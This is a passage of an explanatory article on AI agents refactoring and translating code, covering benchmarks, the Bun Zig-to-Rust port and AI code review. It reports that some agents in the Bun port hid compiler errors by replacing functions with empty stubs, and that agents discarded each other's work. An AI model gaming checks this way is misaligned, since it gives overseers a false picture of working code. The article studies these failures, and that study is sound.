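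In some systems, the model decides what to change and a refactoring tool makes the change. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes EM-Assist, in which a model suggests which part of an overlong function to move into its own function. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) goes further and forbids its agent to edit code. The agent proposes new names, a developer accepts or rejects each one, and the editor's rename tool carries out the accepted changes. The agent edits only the comments, which the rename tool can't update. If the tool works properly, the model can harm the program only by giving something a bad name. But this approach works only for refactorings the editor supports.

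### How often free rewriting breaks the code

In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) measured what happens without that protection. They took 10,000 pairs of a method (a function inside a class) and its tests from ten open-source Java projects, and had four models refactor the code. They excluded any answer in which a detection tool found no refactoring, so a model couldn't pass by returning the original code. A refactoring passed if it compiled and all its tests succeeded. In the median project, GPT-4o's first attempts passed 80.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet's 77.2%, Qwen2.5-Coder's 73.1% and StarCoder2's 66.1%. Adding up to five worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference.

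These are older models, and newer ones probably do better on a first attempt, but the causes of failure are still informative. In a sample of 300 failures, the model had misunderstood the surrounding code or invented something in 24%, renamed things wrongly or inconsistently in 15%, and added new functionality or variables in 14%. About 10% were syntax errors, which any compiler catches, and 9% were neglected edge cases.

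Cordeiro and colleagues then built a repair system, RefactorAssist, and tried it on StarCoder2's failures. Its first stage, which uses no language model, restores import lines that StarCoder2 deleted, closes unmatched brackets and corrects obvious type mismatches. This alone raised the median project's pass rate by 8.3 percentage points, to 74.4%. Across all refactorings, the rate rose from 68.4% to 80.3%.

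In the second stage, GPT-4o reads the error log and a comparison of the old and new code, then explains what went wrong. StarCoder2 uses the explanation to try again, and the system reruns the tests. The pass rate reached 85.1% after one round, 89.7% after three and 93.4% after ten. With only the error log and the comparison, the system repaired 39.7% of the failures left over from the first stage. Adding GPT-4o's explanation raised that to 70.8%. With this feedback, StarCoder2, the weakest of the four models, ended with a pass rate well above that of the best model's first attempts.

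After ten rounds, 6.6% of the refactorings still failed. Judging by the causes of earlier failures, Cordeiro and colleagues think the remaining failures probably involve deeper semantic errors, such as misread context, invented functionality, or renames that missed some uses of a name.

The 93.4% pass rate may overstate how often the repairs were correct. The repairs were evaluated with the same tests that guided them, and as with bug fixes, a repair can pass those tests and still be wrong. A repair that restored the original code would also pass. The system tells the model to keep the intended refactoring, but the pass rate doesn't measure whether it did. The projects were also unusually well tested, with at least 1,000 working tests each, and every target was a single method or class.

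### Failures in the corners

Peitek and colleagues had GPT-5.1, a newer model, refactor each program five times in a row. They had usable tests for 154 of their 230 programs and didn't show the model the tests. They ran 59,489 tests and, after setting aside superficial failures such as reworded error messages, found that 1,070 (1.8%) failed. The refactoring didn't cause all of these failures, since a few tests failed even on the original programs. The pass rate fell by less than 1% with each round.

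The failures were typically in edge cases such as empty input, while the rest of the program still worked. For example, a function that averages prices might return zero for an empty list before the refactoring but crash afterwards, because the shorter version divides by the number of prices without checking whether it is zero. Occasionally a later round fixed the error.

This looks much better than the 19% of first attempts that GPT-4o got wrong in Cordeiro and colleagues' experiment, but Peitek and colleagues counted tests, while Cordeiro and colleagues counted refactorings that passed every test. If each program has 20 tests and a broken program fails only one of them, a 1% failure rate among tests means that 20% of the programs are broken. The programs in Peitek and colleagues' study were also fairly common algorithms from a public repository, so GPT-5.1 had probably seen many of them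 in training. A smaller trial on 17 recent files found similar patterns of rewriting, but the robustness check on correctness covered only the original set.

Wang and colleagues' measure is closer to Cordeiro's, because a run counted only if every behaviour test passed. On the 30 tasks that kept the program in its original language, agents preserved its behaviour in 86.5% of runs. The agents were trying to speed the programs up, which may require riskier edits than tidying does. Some of the failures were very narrow. One agent rewrote Python code for handling network addresses and passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks, failing only three that involved obscure rules about dividing a network into parts. A project whose own tests didn't cover those rules would have accepted the change.

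### Refactoring across many files

A refactoring often requires updating every part of a codebase that uses the changed code. *SWE-Refactor* (2026), a benchmark of refactorings from Java projects, mostly doesn't test this, since its tasks change an average of 1.1 files. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scores 75% on it.

Shi and colleagues built SWE-Bench ProMax to test larger changes. It has 170 tasks in seven programming languages, and the developers' own solutions change an average of 11.5 files, not counting tests. One task, from NASA's flight software, involves 244 files. Experts rewrote the instructions and removed unfair tests. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of the tasks, though newer models have since appeared. With a simpler set of tools, GPT-5.2 completed only 21.8%, so the score depends partly on the software around the model.

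The most common failure was stopping too early. Agents often edited the central files correctly, then left other code, configuration files or tests unchanged. This is often easy to notice because the program won't build. It doesn't always mean the agent changed the program's behaviour. The developers had updated their tests along with the code, so an agent that left part of the old structure in place could fail the new tests even if the program still behaved as before.

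*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) used even larger tasks, with 100 refactorings that changed an average of 91.5 files and about 2,600 lines. It used the projects' tests to check behaviour, and automatic rules to check whether the old code patterns had gone and the new ones had appeared. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 avoided a major regression on 76% of tasks, and its combined score for behaviour and following instructions was 69.6%. That score is higher than its result on the smaller ProMax tasks partly because CodeTaste gives partial credit for following the instructions, whereas ProMax gives no credit unless every test passes.

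Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided a major regression on only 43% of the CodeTaste tasks. Thillen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 tended to edit each place individually, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across the whole codebase. Replacing `total` with `sum` this way would also turn `subtotal` into `subsum`, and might change text that customers see. A rename tool avoids this mistake because it changes only the chosen variable, so an agent that had one would need search-and-replace less.

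### Whether the new structure is better

The instructions in those tasks already specified the better structure. Thillen and colleagues also gave agents the same codebases with only a few words about the area to improve, and checked whether the agents made the same refactoring as the developers. No agent scored above 8%. GPT-5.2's score rose from 7.9% to 15.1% when it wrote a plan first, and to 20.6% when a judge with access to the developers' solution picked the closest of several plans. Some agents focused on a detail, such as a typo in a class name. Others added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of lines.

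A low score here doesn't prove bad judgement, because a different refactoring might have been just as good. *RefAgent* (2025) reports better results on eight Java projects. Its agents' choices of what to refactor matched the developers' with a median F1 score of 79%, where F1 penalises both missed opportunities and extra ones. The results can both be right, since finding code that needs work is easier than settling on the same redesign and carrying it out across 90 files.

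Another approach is to measure the code itself. "Code smells" are patterns that often indicate poor design, such as very long functions or deeply nested conditions. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had two versions of an agent, both using a small open model, refactor the same 24,620 single-file programs. One version could consult a tool from CodeScene, where Borg works, that lists smells and scores the code from 1 to 10. The other worked without the tool, and neither had access to the tests.

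| Language | Passed tests, without tool | Passed tests, with tool | Passed and scored higher, without tool | Passed and scored higher, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 62.1% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 42.8% |
| Java | 77.2% | 68.6% | 33.6% | 54.8% |
| Python | 82.4% | 78.7% | 34.4% | 60.3% |

Without the tool, the agent mostly renamed things. With it, the agent more often split long functions into shorter ones, which raised the score more than renaming did but also broke more programs. The tool helped least on the lowest-scoring files, where the agent was less likely to produce a working improvement with it than without it.

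The same score guided the agent and determined whether it had succeeded, much as the tests did in RefactorAssist. Some of the gain made other aspects of the design worse. The shorter functions had to pass data to one another, and the number of Java functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found a similar problem in an experiment on model-written code. Feeding an automatic analyser's warnings back to a model reduced the number of warnings, but a language model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested. A lower smell count also does not show that the program still works, so *REFINE* (2026) reports the two separately.

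*Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 3,907 commits to real Java projects that agents described as refactoring. Most came from OpenAI's Codex. The median change in the number of design smells was zero, but changes that altered both a function's body and the way other code calls it shortened classes by a median of about 15 lines. The agents' mix of large and small refactorings was close to that of human programmers, but only 1% of the agents' commits were meant to remove duplicated code, compared with 14% for people. These measures don't capture clearer names, or whether such names save work when the code is maintained over the long run.

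The same study found a practical obstacle to merging refactorings without review. Of the refactorings it detected in agents' commits, 37% were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring, which suggests that agents often restructure nearby code while fixing a bug or adding a feature. In a mixed commit, the old program is not a dependable oracle, because a difference in behaviour could be an intended change or a regression. The study advises teams to have agents put refactorings in separate commits, where any difference in behaviour is suspect.

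## Code translation: whether the new program does what the old one did

Translation avoids the mixed commits that make refactorings hard to check, because the new program should do only what the old one did. The old program is both the oracle and the specification, including details that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's guide to large code migrations (2026) gives this as one reason the work suits agents. Many agents can also translate a codebase's files at once, and each compiler error or failed test gives an agent its next task.

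The difficulty is that two programming languages can attach different meanings to code that looks the same.

### Where languages disagree

The century function showed that languages can round division differently. Several other differences between them also cause no error message. The remainder of −7 divided by 3 is 2 in Python and −1 in Java. Python rounds 2.5 to 2, while C rounds it to 3. Python's whole numbers can grow without limit, but a Java `int` that passes 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a large negative number.

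Memory management is harder to translate, because the old program may not contain the information that the new language requires. In C or Zig, a function can reserve memory, fill it and hand it to its caller, which must free it later. Often only a comment records this requirement. Rust's types must show which part of the program owns each piece of memory, so the translator has to read every caller to work out the owner.

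A line-by-line translation can introduce concurrency bugs. A JavaScript function normally finishes before another starts, so it can safely read a bank balance, subtract a withdrawal and store the result. In a Java server that handles requests in parallel, the same steps could let two withdrawals read the same balance, and the stored balance would then reflect only one of them.

Translation is also harder when the target language lacks a function that the original program uses. Python's `eval`, for example, runs a piece of text as code, and Java and C++ have no built-in equivalent. Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) found in *Beyond Translation Accuracy* that language models often write their own replacement, which tends to be incomplete.

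Finally, some programs have no single behaviour to preserve. A C programmer might test for overflow like this:

```c
if (x + 1 < x) return OVERFLOW;
```

The C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the check. The program then behaves differently depending on the compiler and its settings. The source code alone doesn't determine what the translation should do, so the oracle is one particular compiled copy of the program.

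### Fixed rules and language models

A rule-based translator, or transpiler, has a fixed rule for each construct in the old language. A rule for Python's whole-number division could produce this Java:

```java
static int century(int year) {
    return Math.floorDiv(year - 1, 100) + 1;
}
```

`Math.floorDiv` rounds down, as Python does, so this version returns 0 for year 0. The rule works everywhere the translator applies it, including places where the numbers can never be negative and an ordinary `/` would be easier to read. After a few thousand such substitutions, the Java reads like Python written in Java syntax. Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) add in *CodeTransBenchmark* that rule sets are expensive to maintain and never complete, and that some rules are wrong.

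A language model is more likely to write `/`, as a Java programmer would. That gives readable code and is nearly always right, but the model translates each division separately and can get one wrong among thousands. Choosing between fixed rules and a language model is like choosing between a rename tool and free rewriting in refactoring. A team can combine rules and a model by putting the rules in the model's instructions, but nothing guarantees that it will follow them.

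Researchers first built learned code translators with statistical methods borrowed from the translation of human languages, but these needed many pairs of matching programs and handled long programs poorly. Early neural networks had similar limits. Around 2020, transformer models learned to translate from large collections of code in each language, without matched pairs. According to Kowalczuk and colleagues, these models remained expensive to train and often unstable, and general-purpose LLMs have since replaced them.

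### How differential testing works

Differential testing is a systematic way to compare the old and new programs. A tester picks an input and runs both programs on it from the same starting point, with the same files, database and clock. The tester then removes differences that don't matter, such as the time printed in a log, and compares the rest. If the results differ, the tester looks for the simplest input that still produces the difference, and someone decides whether the translation is wrong or the difference is acceptable. If the results match, the tester tries other inputs.

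For the century function, the whole procedure fits in a few lines. Here, `java_century` stands for a call to the translated program:

```python
for _ in range(1_000_000):
    year = random.randint(1, 3000)
    assert century(year) == java_century(year)
```

All million comparisons succeed with the original translation, which used `/`, because the two versions agree from year 1 onwards. If the tester draws years from the whole range of a Java `int`, the first comparison has about an even chance of exposing the fault, because half of the years in that range are zero or negative and the versions disagree on 99% of those.

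The `floorDiv` version passes that search too, but it is still wrong for the lowest possible `int`. Subtracting 1 from that value in Java wraps round to a large positive number, which puts the year in century 21,474,837. A million random draws have about one chance in 4,300 of including that input. Testers therefore add boundary values by hand, such as zero, the largest and smallest numbers, and empty text. They also use fuzzers, programs that repeatedly alter inputs and favour those that reach code no earlier input has reached.

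If the old and new programs give the same output on n recorded inputs drawn at random from real use, the true share of mismatches is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 matching payslips, that limit is 0.03%, so a payroll company that issues a million payslips a month could still get up to about 300 of them wrong.

Anthropic describes a port that relied on this method. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the outputs, and Krieger counted every difference as a bug. He ran the whole migration three times, revising the rules after each run and discarding the first two results. After the seven scenarios passed, Claude designed a larger set of tests and ran it on four successive nights, fixing what broke. These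 tests exposed small faults that none of the scenarios had covered. Anthropic doesn't say how many faults there were or how many turned up later.

### When the test set-up causes the failure

A correct translation can also fail its tests. Rabbi and colleagues studied 6,164 translations of small programs between C, C++, Java, Python and Go, of which about 600 failed at first. They examined 150 of those failures, all from GPT-4o, and attributed a failure to the test set-up only if the program passed after they corrected the set-up and left the translated code unchanged.

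Some C programs failed because the script that compiled them didn't link the math library. Correct Python programs timed out because the benchmark's time limit was meant for a faster language. In one of the three benchmarks, a model had converted the tests from Python to Java and made mistakes in roughly 5–10% of the 164 cases.

The study doesn't report what share of all the failures were false, so its results can't be used to correct a published score. Some easily repaired failures also came from the translation itself rather than the set-up. Some translations contained the right logic but never called it, so they printed nothing. A short script can fix that, but a user would rightly call the program broken. Rabbi and colleagues list these cases separately, as faults that depend on the model.

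Kowalczuk and colleagues found an even larger effect from how code is extracted from a model's answer. They tested eight open models small enough to run on a company's own computers. The models often surrounded their code with explanations despite instructions not to, and the compiler then rejected the whole answer. A better extraction method raised measured accuracy by about 53% on average, in relative terms. Current agents seldom leave such mistakes in place because they compile and run their own code, but a missing library setting would make even a perfect translation fail, whichever model wrote it.

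### C and COBOL

Much of the demand for translation comes from old code in C and COBOL. C lets a program read or write memory that it has already freed, which is a common source of security flaws. Rust's compiler rejects code that could do this. A Rust programmer marks code the compiler can't check, such as calls to C libraries, as `unsafe` and takes responsibility for it.

C2Rust, a rule-based translator, turns C into Rust that behaves the same way, but it puts nearly everything in `unsafe` code, which gives up most of the protection that was the reason for switching. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, short for "Translating All C to Rust", began in 2024 and has the harder goal of automatically producing the kind of safe Rust that a skilled programmer would write. One obstacle is that C uses the same type, a pointer to characters, for a single letter, a piece of text, memory a function owns and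 memory it has only borrowed. Rust has a different type for each, so the translator has to infer which the C programmer meant. The C program's behaviour is also an imperfect standard for judging the translation, because a good translation should behave differently on an input that makes the C program read freed memory.

COBOL arithmetic needs particular care. COBOL stores money as decimal digits and drops any that don't fit unless the programmer asks for rounding. A 3% deduction from £33.50 is £1.005, which COBOL normally stores as £1.00. A Java version that rounds to the nearest penny, with halves going up, stores £1.01. Both results look reasonable, but only £1.00 matches the old program's output. COBOL migrations have also been very expensive to do by hand. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which spent more than $750 million and five years moving its platform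 from COBOL to Java.

For C, the most informative large case is a port from Zig, a newer language in which programmers also manage memory by hand.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs, tests and packages JavaScript, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025. Claude translated Bun from Zig to Rust in May 2026, so the company had an interest in a success. But Anthropic's own product Claude Code runs on Bun, and a bad port would have hurt it. The fullest account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, who now works at Anthropic.

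Sumner ported Bun because memory bugs kept appearing. The team already ran its tests with a tool that detects memory errors, but it was still fixing crashes and leaks one at a time. He expected a small team to need a year to rewrite the 535,496 lines of Zig, which he couldn't justify. He decided to spend a week finding out whether an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 could do it.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a rulebook that required agents to keep the old program's structure, even where a Rust programmer would have chosen another. Other agents then examined every field of every data structure, worked out how long its memory had to last, and recorded the answer in a second file for the translators.

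Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. According to Anthropic's guide, the trial tested the rules by having one agent translate the files by the rulebook, another translate them as an experienced Rust engineer would, and a third compare the results and write new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the codebase.

For the full translation, up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each file, two more looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writing agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Two minutes into the first attempt, agents sharing a folder began setting aside or discarding one another's work with version-control commands, so Sumner banned those commands and restarted.

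None of the resulting code worked at first. Once the agents had untangled the dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones, which hid the problem without fixing it, as the early return did in the shop's billing program. Sumner usually changed the instructions that had produced such code rather than correcting it by hand. In this case, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify.

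Bun's test suite has about 60,000 tests on Linux, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later the agents had reduced that to 23. Sumner merged the port on May 14, eleven days after starting, when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He confirmed that the tests were actually running and reports that nobody had deleted or skipped any.

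An outside customer would have paid about $165,000 for the model use, or roughly 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He read many of the new files alongside the originals and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, but he doesn't claim to have read all million new lines, so most of the assurance had to come from the tests, the compiler and the agents' reviews.

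Each of those checks caught mistakes that another would have missed. In one translated file, the program passed an object to a C library to be closed later, then immediately freed the object. The library would have used the freed memory and then tried to free it again. The Rust compiler accepted the code because it can't check what a C library does. A reviewing agent found the error by reading the code.

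### What the tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Sumner attributes most of them to code that looks the same in both languages but means different things. In simplified form, one looked like this:

```
assert(list.insert(item));          // Zig
debug_assert!(list.insert(item));   // Rust
```

Both lines insert an item and check that it worked, but the Rust line does so only in developers' test builds. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the insertion always happens. Rust removes `debug_assert!`, along with everything inside its brackets, from the version that users receive. The released build never added the item to the list, and some web pages failed to update when a programmer edited them.

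Another regression came from a placeholder. Bun keeps long file names in blocks of memory. An agent that didn't have the right block size put in 64 where the Zig code had 2,048, and left a comment that a later stage should correct it, but none did. This cut the maximum number of file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached the new limit, but none of the tests did.

The lower limit also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code, an attempt to write one place past the end of a list. On macOS and Linux, the team had compiled the Zig version without checks for such errors, so it would have overwritten whatever memory came next. The Rust version stopped with an error, which is strictly a change in behaviour, though most users would prefer a crash to silent corruption.

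Rust's protection is also limited by `unsafe` blocks, which contain about 4% of the new code. Most are a single line that calls a C or C++ library, but a wrong assumption in one such line can corrupt memory that safe code uses later, so more of the program depends on these blocks than the percentage suggests. A port that preserved the old structure was bound to have many of them. Sumner expects the share to fall as the team rewrites the code in a more natural Rust style, but that refactoring has its own risks.

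### Andrew Kelley's objections, and replies to them

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, admits in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) that he hadn't believed the technology could produce such a port. In his best technical objection, he asks why Bun's test suite had missed so many bugs in the Zig version if it was good enough to justify merging a million unreviewed lines.

Tests for a port can be less thorough than tests for the original program because they only have to reveal differences from the old version, not every fault in it. The old bugs were also mostly memory errors that occur only on rare paths or with unlucky timing, so tests rarely trigger them. Rust's compiler checks every path in the safe parts of the code for many of these errors.

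Kelley's argument still holds for ordinary mistakes of logic. In normal development, programmers leave most of the untested code alone, so it keeps working, but a port rewrites all of it at once. The file-name limit was a mistake of this kind.

He also disputes that changing the language was the remedy. He thinks teams eliminate bugs by spending time on them, and cites TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, as a project that did. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) supports the port but concedes part of his argument. According to its technical analysis, which was drafted by two AI models, one of them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Zig has its own tools for finding leaks and double frees, and a thorough restructuring in Zig might have worked too. Nobody knows which would have cost less. Rust's advantage, according to the analysis, is that its compiler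 reports many errors before the program runs, while Zig's tools find them only on paths that a test exercises.

Kelley also objects to crediting the port for Bun's smaller size and higher speed, because some of the gains came from settings and clean-up that were also possible in Zig. AkitaOnRails agrees that too many things changed at once to separate their effects.

Prisma, an outside company that hosts customers' applications on Bun, has published its own comparison of the Zig and Rust versions. It had found two serious faults in the Zig version. In one, a program that repeatedly read the same stored file used more and more memory until the system killed it. The Zig version passed 900 MB after about 96 reads, while the Rust version stayed near 118 MB through 4,096. In the other, database connections never recovered after the host paused and resumed an application, but they did recover in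 Prisma's tests of the Rust version. Prisma launched its service on the Rust version before that version's official release, but says people still need to audit the `unsafe` code and review the translation. The disappearance of two known faults doesn't show how many new ones the port introduced.

### Defects since July 2026

Sumner's count of 19 dates from July 8, when the Rust version was available only as a preview and inside Claude Code. The first official release followed on August 20. An update came two weeks later, and its release notes, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list 202 fixed issues and label 15 of them as regressions in version 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, some downloads lost their last part, and on macOS, Bun couldn't find certain addresses that a company's private network supplied.

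The notes don't identify which of these came from the translation, and other changes in version 1.4.0 could also have broken something. The announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026), covers more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3, several new features and a change in how Bun manages memory. The port therefore caused at least 19 regressions and possibly over 30. Finding the exact number would mean tracing each fault to the commit that caused it.

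The next day's update, described in *Bun v1.4.2* (2026), fixed two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. These can't be translation errors, since they came from work done after the port. One was a memory leak, in which a timer kept a reference to data the program no longer needed. Moving to Rust doesn't prevent such leaks, because data that is still referenced counts as in use.

### A port with closer human direction

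In early 2026 Andreas Kling, founder of the Ladybird browser, used Claude Code and Codex to move part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. He chose what to port and in what order, and guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The work took about two weeks and produced roughly 25,000 lines of Rust, compared with Bun's 780,000.

Kling required the C++ and Rust versions to produce identical output, byte for byte. The ported code converts JavaScript first into a tree that represents its structure, then into simple instructions for the engine, and he compared both the trees and the instructions. He also browsed the web with the two versions running side by side, so every script on every page served as a differential test. A mistake would have shown up in the tree or the instructions even if the page looked right. Bun's tests, by contrast, mostly checked what users could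 observe.

Kling reported no regressions across more than 52,000 standard JavaScript tests and 12,000 of the project's own. Bun also had no failing tests when it merged, and people found its 19 regressions afterwards, so the two counts aren't comparable. Ladybird's port was also smaller. At Bun's rate of known regressions per line of Rust, a port of 25,000 lines would be expected to have about 0.6, and chance alone would produce none more than half the time. The two projects can't show whether closer human direction prevents mistakes, but Ladybird does show that a smaller port allows much stricter comparison.

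### Projects without a strong test suite

As Willison (2026) points out, Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the team could run the same suite on the Zig and Rust versions. Most projects lack this advantage because their tests are in the same language as the program, and many of those tests call internal functions that won't exist after a translation. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz lists three conditions for repeating the result: an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code well, and the money for model use. By a robust suite he means one where, if the tests pass, "you know it works", a standard that even Bun's suite didn't meet.

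When a project has weak tests, Anthropic advises having agents build the missing checks from the old program. Agents can rewrite existing tests so that they exercise the program only through its external interface. The team should then check that the new tests pass on the original program and fail on deliberately broken copies. These tests may record the old program's faults as correct, which is a weakness in debugging but usually what a team wants in translation.

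The old program returns an output for any input it receives, but it can't provide a list of the inputs that matter. Someone has to know, for example, that the payroll has a special rule for employees who change tax codes in mid-month, or that a customer's software relies on the exact wording of an error message. An established test suite contains much of this knowledge, built up from years of bug reports. Without one, a team can record real inputs and replay them on both versions, but it has to record for long enough, because payroll data from October won't run the code that closes the tax year in April.

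## Whether AI review can stand in for human review

Someone who reads the code may notice a fault that no recorded input triggers. In the Bun port, most of the readers were agents, and Monperrus would leave all routine review to agents. How much a team would lose by doing so depends first on how many defects human reviewers find.

### What human reviewers find

The best-known studies predate coding agents and measured what reviewers write, not what they miss. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, sorted 570 review comments from teams at Microsoft. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logical errors such as a forgotten corner case, while 29% suggested tidier or more readable code. Yet 44% of the 873 programmers they surveyed ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing. Reviewers said the hardest part was understanding why the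 author had made the change. Those who already knew the files found subtler problems.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports similar figures from Microsoft. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about keeping the code easy to maintain. But Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the share of comments about defects doesn't measure the share of defects found. If three of a reviewer's 20 comments are about defects, the figure is 15% whether the change contained three defects or thirty.

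For *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) asked 44 Google developers about a change that a colleague had just reviewed. Only two said that the comments had found a bug, though all 44 considered review at Google valuable. One of the company's first employees told the researchers that review was introduced mainly to make people write code that others could understand. Most of the changes probably had no bug to find, so two in 44 doesn't measure how often reviewers catch the bugs that exist. Google's programmers were making about 20,000 changes a day, so the same rate across the company would mean some 900 bugs caught daily, although an estimate from two replies is very rough.

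Monperrus puts review at 10–15% of working hours and cites the Google study, but that study, by Sadowski and colleagues, measured an average of 3.2 hours a week, which is 8% of a 40-hour week. Czerwonka and colleagues give six hours a week, which does come to 15%.

None of these studies measured the chance that a human reader catches a harmful mistake, which is what a team needs to know before it drops human review. They do show that reviewers are more useful when they know the code. At Microsoft, developers found only 33% of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third time. Comments were also less useful on changes that touched 20 or more files. Large changes to code that nobody on the team knows well are therefore the hardest to review, and agents can produce a lot of them.

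### More code for the same reviewers

The amount of code is growing faster than the attention people give it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software openly. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Meanwhile, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines, whether or not the changes showed signs of AI authorship. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer may have less to say about cleaner code or may leave small points to an AI reviewer.

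People don't seem to find AI-written changes easy to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also asked what a change was for, discussed how to test it and passed on knowledge.

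### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The most direct recent test of AI reviewers comes from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). It used 90 patches that agents had written for Django, all of which passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A stricter set of tests, followed by a check of every label, classed 35 as correct and 55 as false passes, meaning wrong patches that had passed the original tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the original issue and the project's code, and could write and run their own tests, but they had no access to the internet, the official fix or the stricter tests.

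| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even the best reviewer, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches. About one in six of all the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. If 1,000 passing patches had that error rate, Opus would reject about 91 of the 167 wrong ones and 48 of the 833 correct ones. About one in 11 of the patches it accepted would still be wrong.

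An AI review costs 12 cents, and with these rates it pays for itself if the average wrong patch would cost more than about $1.30. A $50 human review is justified only if the expected loss is large. This is a good case for adding an AI reviewer, but it doesn't justify removing the human reviewer unless the mistakes the AI misses would cost little or the human would have missed them too.

At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without producing any reasoning first, and six of them were wrong. Every review without reasoning ended in approval. These approvals resembled the human ones that Monperrus calls rubber stamps.

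The reviewers may have done better than the table suggests, because some of the stricter tests check behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. Shen and colleagues used a model to assess this for the 55 wrong patches, and it classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the issue for only 6 and not required for 32. The reviewers may have been right to accept some of those 32. The researchers also build a tool that uses AI review to check changes, so they had no obvious reason to make AI review look bad.

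Django is also a public project, so the models may have seen its fixes in training. Given only the issue, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the issue. This didn't obviously make it a better reviewer. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its reasoning drew on a remembered fix and 46% when it didn't, though the patches in the first group may have been harder to judge. On a company's private code, the models would have no fixes to remember, but the study doesn't show whether their reviews would be better or worse.

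Shen and colleagues didn't give the patches to human reviewers, so their study can't show whether people would have caught more than the AI did. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* does compare people with agents, but on ordinary projects where nobody knew the true number of defects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions, significantly less than they adopted from people. The adopted suggestions from agents increased the code's length and complexity more than those from people did. The suggestions developers didn't adopt weren't necessarily wrong, because busy developers may ignore good advice from a tool more readily than from a colleague.

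A reviewing agent should also be compared with other uses of the same number of model calls. Kadam gave several methods an equal number of calls. On most measures of code quality, generating several solutions and picking one with an automatic ranker did at least as well as having a second agent criticise the code.

### False alarms and a preference for one's own work

An agent may act on a false alarm that a person could dismiss. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents the comments that GitHub Copilot's review tool made on five pull requests that had no defects. Each of the two models tested edited the code anyway in 12 of 15 runs, and every unnecessary edit could introduce a regression. On the defective pull requests, adding Copilot's review made no statistically significant difference compared with letting the agent work alone.

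Adding reviewers makes false alarms more frequent if any one of them can block a change. Three reviewers that each independently reject 6% of correct changes would together reject 17%. One remedy is to give a reviewer a narrow job. AAIF reports that at Datadog, where nearly 10,000 pull requests go through each week, the reviewing agent looks only for reliability risks and has to verify each one before raising it.

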